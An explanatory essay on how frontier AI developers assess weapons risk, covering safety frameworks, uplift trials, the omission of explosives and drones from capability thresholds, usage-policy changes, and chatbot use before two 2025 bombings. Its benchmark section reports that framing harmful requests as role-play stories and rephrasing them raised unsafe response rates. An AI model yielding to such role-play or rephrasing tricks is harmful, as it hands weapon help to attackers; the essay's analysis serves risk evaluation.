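# Conventional, autonomous and novel weapons in frontier AI risk assessment

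## What it means to assess a model for weapons risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test whether the models could help someone cause severe harm, and a good part of that testing concerns weapons. Most of the published work covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Far less covers explosives, armed drones, the choice of military targets or weapons that nobody has built yet. Much of the testing on nuclear weapons is classified.

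A developer usually describes its testing in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the severe risks the developer assesses and what it does when a model reaches a set level. The first framework appeared in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

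Each framework divides harm into risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, and the developer assesses each domain as a unit. Within a domain, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Thresholds let a company commit to safeguards before any model has the dangerous ability that would require them.

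A threshold worded in terms of help requires a way to measure that help. The measure is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person or group does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. A model that repeats what any library holds gives little uplift, however unpleasant its answers. Developers disagree about which tools to compare against. OpenAI's "High" threshold uses the tools of 2021. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers belong to, records that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft compared its models with whatever was currently available, including models that anyone can download. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little to what its predecessors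 already allow, so no single release crosses the threshold even though the total keeps growing.

The meaning of "uplift" is unsettled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used the word for the change from one model version to the next, a measurement that involves no humans.

### Four meanings of "covered"

When a developer says that it covers explosives, it may mean any of four things. Its usage policy, the rules for what customers may do with its models, may forbid asking how to make a bomb (Anthropic's does so explicitly, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms). The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests. It may look for users who disguise the question and get an answer anyway, using a classifier (a model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless)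 or staff investigators who can close accounts. Or it may have run an evaluation that measures uplift, which is how much closer the model's answers bring a user to a working bomb than a web search would. Even if the first three work perfectly, the developer needs this evaluation to know whether the model provides uplift.

There seems to be no published threshold for explosives, and no published evaluation result that an outsider could check. The table of threat models in METR's survey does not list explosives for any of the twelve frameworks. But Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes uplift tests, run with government and private partners, in domains that include high-yield explosives.

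Anthropic distinguishes between the two kinds of test. Its "safety evaluations" check whether the model follows the usage policy, while its risk assessments measure uplift. A high refusal rate suggests that the safeguards work, but it does not show how much harm would follow if they failed, which is what a threshold is supposed to track.

An alarming answer from a model is not enough to establish uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which were which. By one of their measures, the model gave expert-level instructions across the domains, but they could confirm material uplift over a search engine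 only in the radiological domain.

### An uplift study, step by step

For many weapons, the hard part is carrying out the plan, and a plan on paper doesn't show whether someone can do that. The largest public attempt to measure this is a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

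A study like this has to begin with a threat. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), who ran an earlier pilot at Los Alamos, argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk. Hong and colleagues took as their threat a novice who tries to build a virus from its known genetic sequence, and turned this threat into five laboratory tasks with harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease.

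They then recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone safety training and four hours of practice with language models. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For the second group, language models were blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute without those safeguards.

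Because random assignment decides who gets the models, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck should come from the models. This holds only if the control group doesn't use them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for such tests, warns that members of a control group can open a commercial chatbot at home. In this trial, four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

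The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Assessors decided whether each sample passed without knowing which group it came from. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was success at all three core tasks.

Four people in the group with models managed it, or 5.2%, against five with the internet only, or 6.6%. Chance easily explains a gap of that size. The single tasks looked slightly better for the models, as the rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* show:

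| Task | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Because so few people finished the core sequence, one or two lucky participants could substantially change the main result. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. It gave an estimated uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean the models hindered participants. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%.

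The models of mid-2025 probably did not give novices a large advantage at this kind of work, but they may well have given them a small one. Concluding that there was "no uplift" would be too strong, because the trial lost most of its statistical power when success rates came out far below the roughly 19% and 40% the researchers had planned for. They calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

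For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's result beforehand. The median forecast was 27% success with models and 12% without. After learning the result, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small shift seems right for a trial this imprecise.

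Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such laboratory trials overstate or understate the real effect. The participants' job was easier than a real attempt because they were given equipment and materials, worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, and never had to combine the steps into a whole project. But they had only eight weeks, and many used the models poorly. For example, 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image.

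The age of the models tested is a bigger problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right components, but only 29 went on to use the right ones with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than 21%, though 41% is best taken as a ceiling because those who chose correctly may also have been more able. Some failures that had been attributed to a lack of manual skill were due to bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could find more uplift, but no such repeat seems to have appeared yet.

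Results look different for tasks that require no manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on biology tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. Nobody has shown that this pattern carries over to other fields. If it does, the Hong trial would be less reassuring about weapons whose main difficulty is design or software than about those whose main difficulty is lab work.

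Trials of this quality are rare because they are slow and expensive. Righetti puts the cost at $1.9 million and the work at more than a year for a team of four, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Developers with a release date run less thorough studies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival's model. The comparison tests whether Beam adds to what people can already get from Kimi K3, which is a narrower question than whether either model helps. Reflection concludes that neither gives novices material uplift, but concedes that the study lacks statistical significance. A null result from so few participants is not enough to support that conclusion.

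### Which weapon, whose hands, what role

The Hong trial concerned a biological threat, a novice, and a model that gives advice. A different threat, user or role for the model would change the assessment.

Specialists group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. Gupta and colleagues define them by how they do harm. Chemical weapons poison, biological weapons use living organisms or the toxins they produce, radiological weapons expose people to radiation or contaminate an area, and nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atoms. A conventional weapon is any other weapon, from a rifle to a cruise missile. Some agencies and companies write CBRNE, adding an E for explosives. The distinction between CBRN and conventional weapons depends on the mechanism and only loosely on the number of dead. Gupta and colleagues counted scenarios aimed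 at 100 casualties or more, and a large conventional bomb can also cause that many.

Most testing assumes that the user is a non-state actor, either a lone individual or a small group with limited training. Some thresholds also cover states. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, had one threshold for significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds and a higher one for substantial uplift to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A trial with undergraduates helps assess the lower threshold but provides very little evidence about the higher one, because a state programme already has a laboratory and trained staff. METR's Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, partly because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define. Unlike terrorists, states do much of their weapons work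 lawfully, so a developer cannot treat every gain in a state's ability as misuse.

In an uplift study, a person makes the weapon with the model's help. But a model can also become part of the weapon or of the system that directs it, for instance as software that steers a drone or proposes targets to an officer. Comparing novices with and without a chatbot doesn't measure the risk from that use, which depends on how the whole system behaves in the field. In the laboratory in Cambridge, a model's bad advice lowered the risk by keeping novices from succeeding, but a similar mistake in targeting software can kill the wrong people.

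## Why frontier frameworks leave conventional weapons out

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all publish frontier safety frameworks. None of the seven appears to have a capability threshold for explosives, armed drones or targeting. Three have thresholds that, at least as written, cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

In the table, "assessed" means that a threshold covers the weapon, even if the developer has published no test results. "Watched" means that the developer names the weapon as a concern but does not appear to measure its models against a threshold for it. "Absent" means that the weapon falls outside every risk domain the developer lists.

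| Developer | Version | Explosives | Armed drones | Targeting | Military research | Nuclear | Radiological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Watched | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025, plus legal framework of May 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Watched | Watched |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Assessed | Assessed |
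| Meta | 1.1, July 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Assessed | Assessed |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Assessed | Assessed |
| xAI | August 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Watched | Watched |

The first row follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas version 2.2 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where automated research could threaten international security, but for now it evaluates only automated research on AI itself. The company also runs uplift tests for high-yield explosives, but no threshold in the policy depends on them.

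OpenAI has two documents in force. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", which the company measures for each major release, and five "Research Categories", which it studies but does not yet measure this way. Nuclear and radiological weapons fall under the Research Categories. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It lists CBRN as a whole, but the tiers that define dangerous levels of ability mention only biological and chemical threats. When OpenAI (2026) published this framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

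OpenAI is revising that foundation. The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and security, and adds no weapon domain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of development. OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

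The other five rows are based mainly on what METR recorded in December 2025, and those companies may have revised their frameworks since. METR lists the risk domains that each company names, so "absent" in these rows is inferred from that list. xAI is a doubtful case because it includes CBRN under malicious use but, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, has modelled threats only for biological and chemical weapons.

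### Four tests for what belongs in a framework

No developer in the table appears to explain in its framework why conventional weapons are missing. The nearest thing to an official explanation is the report of June 2025 in which the Frontier Model Forum described the kind of risk that frameworks suit best. Such a risk has four features:

- Heightened marginal risk. The model makes harm more likely than it would be with existing tools such as search engines. The Forum's example is a model that lets low-skilled people build chemical weapons that once required a well-resourced state.
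- Severity and scale. The harm could reach many people or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility. There is a credible pathway from the model to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely.
- Velocity and irreversibility. The harm could be instantaneous or impossible to undo, and may come with too little warning for the developer to react.

OpenAI requires each of its Tracked Categories to meet five criteria. Four closely match the Forum's, and the fifth is that the company can build or adopt an evaluation that measures the ability. The Forum says only that frameworks are "especially valuable" for risks that share its four features. Under OpenAI's rule, someone can therefore defend excluding a weapon by showing that it fails a single criterion.

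The Forum says its members are converging on three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Its report does not mention conventional weapons, so although the tests are the industry's own, any argument that conventional weapons fail them is an inference.

### Applying the tests

Excluding conventional weapons can be defended on the grounds of marginal risk. Conventional attacks are already common, and people built bombs for generations without language models, so a model has less to add than it would for a pathogen that almost nobody can make. But access to information does not make people able to use it. In the Cambridge trial, few of the people who had only the internet finished the core tasks. OpenAI's wording also leaves room for conventional weapons, because it counts an outcome as "net new" if that kind of attacker could not previously have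 achieved it at all, or at that scale or cost, which would include a lone person doing what used to take an organised group.

The defender can reply that the long history of bombings is evidence of a lower barrier, whatever the trial showed about cell culture. The reply seems good for simple explosives. It is much weaker for drones and targeting software, where much of the difficulty is design and code and the history of amateur attacks is short. Without published uplift tests, outsiders cannot check the premise for either kind of weapon.

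Credibility is an odd reason to exclude conventional weapons, because in the ordinary sense of the word they are a more credible threat than anything the frameworks include. It is plainly credible that someone might build a bomb, while the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have limited evidence about how the risks it does include would lead to harm. A defender of the exclusion has to stress that the pathway must lead to *extreme* harm, and argue that a bombing is credible but a catastrophic one is not. That may be right, but it makes the credibility test a restatement of the severity test.

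Velocity and irreversibility need a similar reading, because an explosion is instantaneous and death is permanent, so a conventional attack literally meets both criteria. The defender would say that the criteria concern whether people can respond before the harm grows. After one bombing, the police can look for the bomber and the developer can tighten its safeguards before the next, whereas a contagious pathogen keeps spreading while everyone reacts. The Forum raises this same concern about missing warning signs, though it does not apply it to bombs.

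That argument assumes that somebody notices the model's part in the first attack and can then respond. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close accounts and change filters. If it has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot recall the copies. The police can still respond to most isolated attacks even when the developer can't. I am less sure that this is true for a series of attacks in quick succession, but the assumption holds well enough to justify treating a bomb differently from an epidemic.

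Apart from the four tests, leaving conventional weapons out rests on the premise that frameworks supplement ordinary safety work, so other rules may still cover a weapon outside the framework. Developers state this premise in general terms. Anthropic says its usage policy and research on societal impacts address concerns that its scaling policy leaves out, and OpenAI says its wider safety work covers harms below its severity threshold. But neither a ban on bomb-making questions nor a refusal rate measures uplift.

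The best defense of leaving conventional weapons out is that some risks are easier to control by monitoring how people use a model than by testing it before release. OpenAI takes this view of influence operations, but its governance framework still lists harmful manipulation as a risk category, with a provisional risk tier. OpenAI could list explosives on the same terms. The defense therefore supports a different method of control but doesn't justify leaving explosives out of the framework.

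### Severity, and a worked example

The case for excluding conventional weapons depends mostly on severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk in terms of existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. An ordinary bombing or drone attack falls far below both thresholds. Neither company states this in writing, but it is easy to infer from their definitions.

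Developers do not apply the severity bar evenly. OpenAI acknowledges that chemical threats are potentially less severe than biological ones and therefore prioritizes biological evaluations, yet it keeps both in the same Tracked Category. A chemical attack may kill no more people than a large bomb. OpenAI uses a much lower bar in its governance framework, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths. A conventional attack can exceed that, but the framework's list of categories still omits conventional weapons.

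OpenAI set the lower bar in its governance framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, and it is free to reserve its Preparedness Framework for worse harms. That explains why the Preparedness Framework leaves out conventional weapons, but not why the governance framework does.

A threshold based on the size of a single event also doesn't account for how many events occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model makes two kinds of attack more likely. One is rare and kills a million people. The other kills five people each time, and the model leads to 20 more of these attacks a year, or 100 extra deaths. The model would add as many expected deaths from the rare attack if it raised that attack's yearly probability by 1 in 10,000.

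| Added yearly chance of the rare attack | Expected extra deaths, rare attack | Expected extra deaths, small attacks | Greater expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | Small attacks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Rare attack |

The ranking flips when the added chance of the rare attack is 1 in 10,000, assuming the model leads to 20 extra small conventional attacks a year. If it leads to only two, the rare attack is the greater harm at any added chance above 1 in 100,000. The premise about marginal risk therefore matters here too, since a model that adds almost nothing to conventional attacks cannot cause many of them.

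A developer that ranks by worst case puts the rare attack first in every row, because it could kill a million people rather than five. The frameworks work roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum says that catastrophic potential can justify including low-probability scenarios, and OpenAI ranks biological evaluations above chemical ones by potential severity. OpenAI does give probability some weight, since its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is meant to catch an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents. But it considers frequency there only after the domain has qualified for inclusion, and none of the developers seems to have published a comparison of expected deaths across different kinds of weapon.

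There is a decent argument for ranking risks by worst case. Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, and the Forum says that when developers put numbers on these risks, they often rely on expert consultation rather than historical data. The outbreak forecasts shifted by only 1 in 1,000 after the Cambridge trial, but that is as large as the biggest added chance in the table (though those forecasts did not concern an outbreak that kills a million). A million deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that the same number spread over many years would not, so counting expected deaths may understate the harm of a rare attack.

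I find this convincing as a reason to test for biological weapons first, but it is a poor reason never to test for anything else. A framework that ranked weapons strictly by their worst case would leave out conventional weapons no matter how many small attacks they were used in.

### Other explanations for the list

The list may not have come from the tests. The Forum wrote the tests down in 2025, when its members already had frameworks, and it presents its report as a survey of existing practice. Tests drawn from existing frameworks would be unlikely to conflict with the choices in them.

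Among the alternative explanations, difficulty of measurement has the best documentary support. OpenAI makes measurability a formal criterion, and Anthropic says that it evaluates AI research first partly because this field is "more tractable to assess" than the others. OpenAI also says nuclear weapons "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", but it still names them as a subject for research. Explosives and drones are not named even as research subjects, so difficulty of measurement can explain why a developer has no threshold for them but not why it doesn't mention them.

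Another possibility is that the list reflects which experts the developers consulted. Threat modelling, which traces how an attacker might use a model to cause a disaster, usually begins with outside specialists. The Frontier Model Forum gives biosecurity and cybersecurity experts as examples of those whom developers invite to workshops. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI defined the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons with the help of groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Such specialists are unlikely to propose scenarios about drones or targeting. But companies could easily have invited biologists because they were already worried about biology, and the published record does not show which came first.

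Copying is easier to show, at least for the criteria. OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and in another that some of its reporting parallels Anthropic's. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable. OpenAI's list is nearly the same, with measurability added. Such borrowing is often sensible, and companies that face the same risks should end up with similar lists. But it means that the lack of an explosives threshold in seven frameworks does not represent seven independent judgements that explosives don't need one.

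The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now reinforces the pattern by naming four risks that signatories must always identify: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same four categories. The Code also requires signatories to follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, so a company cannot treat the four as a complete list. But a company with limited staff will probably look hardest at the risks that a regulator has already named.

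### How well developers look for missing risks

If a framework left out conventional weapons by habit, a good process for finding new risks might correct the omission. Independent graders have found little sign of one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

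The median score for risk identification was 16%. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 47%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting methods that competitors already use. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to a focus on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyberattack.

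The low scores are evidence that the frameworks lack a reliable way to reconsider their lists of risks, but they do not show that the lists are wrong. Explosives and drones are already known risks, so a company could score well on open-ended searching and still leave both out because it judged them less severe. The graders also measured only whether a company had written down a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

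The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks without grading them and found similar unevenness. Google DeepMind attributed its choice of domains to "early research" and did not describe a formal method, but it committed to keep assessing whether other domains could cause severe harm. xAI did not describe a formal process either. Meta had the most explicit process for adding a domain. It holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and designs new assessments if they find any. A conventional weapon could be added this way, but only if the experts judged its outcome catastrophic.

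Anthropic's policy now requires each of its periodic Risk Reports to document the company's criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. This could make the reasoning public, but the policy does not require Anthropic to list the risks it considered and rejected, so a report could comply without mentioning explosives or drones.

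## Conventional explosives and improvised weapons

An improvised explosive device is a bomb built outside any factory or arsenal, usually from materials that shops sell for other purposes. A high-yield explosive is, loosely, one that can kill many people or bring down a building, but the term has no obvious cut-off, and Anthropic used it in its rules for fourteen months without giving one. A bomb can be both improvised and high-yield, as was the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995.

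Explosives work differently from germs and nerve agents. CBRNE probably includes them for emergency planning, because police and hospitals have to prepare for any attack that could hurt a crowd. Frontier safety frameworks select threats by how bad the worst case could be, so they leave explosives out.

Whether a list includes explosives also seems to depend on the list's purpose. A developer can easily add explosives to a list of forbidden requests, because it wants its model to refuse such requests anyway. Adding them to a list of capability thresholds commits the developer to testing every major model for a new kind of harm, and perhaps to paying for new safeguards. Hersman and Nelson write in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (*TIME*, 2026) that frontier companies have publicly committed to mitigating risks across the whole CBRNE range. Even if they have, none of the seven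 frameworks compared above sets a capability threshold for explosives.

### How Anthropic's ban changed

Anthropic has banned work on explosives since at least June 2024. Its later revisions changed which explosives it names alongside weapons of mass destruction.

| In force from | General ban | Explosives named beside CBRN weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Weapons and explosives | None (no CBRN clause) |
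| September 2025 | Weapons and explosives | High-yield explosives |
| November 2026 | Weapons and explosives | Explosive and improvised explosive devices |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited users from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons, explosives or other systems designed to harm people. The next version kept a similar line and added a second, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, that forbade users to synthesize or otherwise develop "high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons". Anthropic announced that version in August 2025, but the summary of changes in its *Usage policy update* (2025) omits the new clause. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico spotted the change by comparing the two texts in *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude*.

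The third version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which appeared on 8 October 2026 and took effect on 12 November, no longer contains the words "high-yield". The clause on CBRN weapons now includes "explosive or improvised explosive devices" and their precursors, and it covers acquiring, testing and planning to use them as well as making them. Small homemade bombs, previously covered only by the general ban, now fall under the same clause as nerve agents. According to La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026), Anthropic attributed the added detail in its weapons rules to attempts to use its models for weapons instructions and control software. It does not seem to have explained why it dropped "high-yield".

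Anthropic's usage policy has therefore become more specific about weapons, while its scaling policy has narrowed and no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons. These changes are consistent because a company can forbid something that it doesn't consider catastrophic.

The wider wording also leaves more to judgement. Read literally, it would stop a quarry from using Claude to design a blast, although Anthropic says its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry. Many precursors have ordinary uses, so asking where to buy one breaks the rule only if the buyer wants to make a bomb, an intention the buyer is unlikely to disclose.

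### Two bombings in 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, an instant before the truck exploded. On 27 December he had asked ChatGPT about acquiring and using explosive materials, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. According to police, he looked into how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks, and how to buy a phone without identifying himself (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" and said this was the first incident he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

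OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had responded with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. That may well be accurate, but OpenAI has a strong interest in saying so.

Fortune (2025) reported that the attack caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned something worse, but the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force of his crude explosives. Nearly a week later, investigators were still not certain what had set them off. Two of the three topics he asked ChatGPT about were shopping questions that a search engine can answer, and a Special Forces soldier presumably knew more about explosives than most people who use a chatbot. ChatGPT probably saved him some time. Experts disagreed about whether its role was cause for concern, according to the Las Vegas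 Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

The second case involved a much bigger bomb. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old who believed that people should not be born without their consent, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to an FBI affidavit summarised in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions from particular materials in late January 2025. The department does not name the application or describe its answers, so there is no public evidence in this case on the central question of what the model gave him.

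Bartkus had help besides the chatbot. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, a Washington state man who shared his views, shipped him about 180 pounds of a precursor chemical, paid for another 90 pounds shortly before the bombing, and spent two weeks at his house "running experiments" with him in the garage. The Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025) reports that, according to police sources, Bartkus was already skilled at assembling explosive devices and had long built rockets. It also reports that Park allegedly owned a recipe similar to the one used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Given Bartkus's skill, Park's supplies and the recipe, the bombing would probably have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot could still have helped with some detail, but only the transcript would show whether it did.

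Both cases came to light because investigators searched a dead man's records. Such a sample leaves out people who asked a chatbot and gave up, and those whose devices nobody examined, so it can't be used to estimate how often models help bombers.

Newer reports describe a wider range of cases but do not establish whether AI provided uplift. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, collects several in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026). He writes that Islamic State operatives have consulted AI about homemade bombs and remote-controlled vehicles to carry them, and he cites a study that found Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, using AI for "weapons troubleshooting" and the design of explosive devices. His one example dated to 2026, a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand, has no evident connection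 to explosives. Brobst does not report what the models answered in any of these cases, or whether the answers worked.

### What the benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks include explosives. FORTRESS, Scale AI's test of how models balance safety and usefulness, treats them as a risk category alongside the four CBRN ones. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, reports results for ten commercial models on 180 prompts drawn from those five categories. For the harmful prompts, the median share of responses that raters judged unsafe was about 60% when the researchers asked directly and about 81% when they put the request in a role-playing story.

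Those figures cover all five categories together. Kumar and colleagues also wrote 200 prompts of their own and reported those results by type of weapon, but none of those prompts involve explosives. Readers can therefore tell from the paper that models have been tested with explosives prompts, but not how the models did on them. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, are also old by now. Results varied widely between developers, and the unsafe share ranged from 2% to 96% depending on the model, the prompts and the method of asking.

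Even a current score for explosives alone would be a refusal rate, or its mirror image. Getting from there to harm takes more terms:

extra successful attacks = number of attempts × share who get an answer × change in the success rate for those who do

A refusal benchmark gives a rough estimate of the second term, and uplift is the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to build a bomb and that 10% would succeed with a search engine. A cautious but very knowledgeable model answers only 5% of them and raises their success rate to 30%, which leads to 10 extra bombs. A permissive but mediocre model answers 95% of them and raises their success rate to 10.5%, which leads to about 5. The benchmark would rank the second model as far more dangerous, although the first led to about twice as many extra bombs.

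The second term is hard to estimate from a benchmark because people can rephrase a question and try again. If a model gives an unsafe answer to 5% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 phrasings has a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse similar ones, but it is still likely to be well above 5%. A benchmark can also overstate the risk, because an unsafe rating does not show that the answer is correct, and a confident but wrong answer could make a bomb less likely to work.

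Almost nothing is public about the third term, since Anthropic has not published the results of its explosives tests. Hersman and Nelson complain more generally that companies that publish tests of pandemic risk do not say whether the same models could aid chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They suspect that companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because the companies lack the classified data needed to carry them out.

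### "The instructions are already public"

OpenAI's reply after the Las Vegas explosion contains the usual argument for expecting little uplift, that the information was already on the internet. This is a good argument about information, but a would-be bomber also has to make the device work, get the materials and go through with the attack, and public instructions matter less for those steps.

Suppose an attacker must overcome every one of these barriers to succeed, so the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances of overcoming each. If 90% of attackers can already find instructions, a model that provides them to everyone increases the number of successful attacks by only a ninth. If only 20% can solve the technical problems that follow, a model that doubles this share doubles the number of successful attacks. These numbers are also invented, and the barriers surely interact.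 The public-instructions argument depends on the assumption that models help mainly where the barrier is already low.

**Information.** Brobst compares two American bombings. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training, weapons manuals and a novel. The Boston Marathon bombers followed instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine, built much smaller devices, and killed five people by his count. He concludes that better access to information produced the deadlier attack. Two cases can't show that, and he also credits planning and logistics. But the comparison weakens the argument that models add little risk when instructions are already public. The sources used for the Oklahoma City bomb were available long before the Boston attack, yet the Boston bombers used a worse one. People don't always find the best public source, so a model could help an attacker by picking it out and translating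 it, even if it reveals nothing secret.

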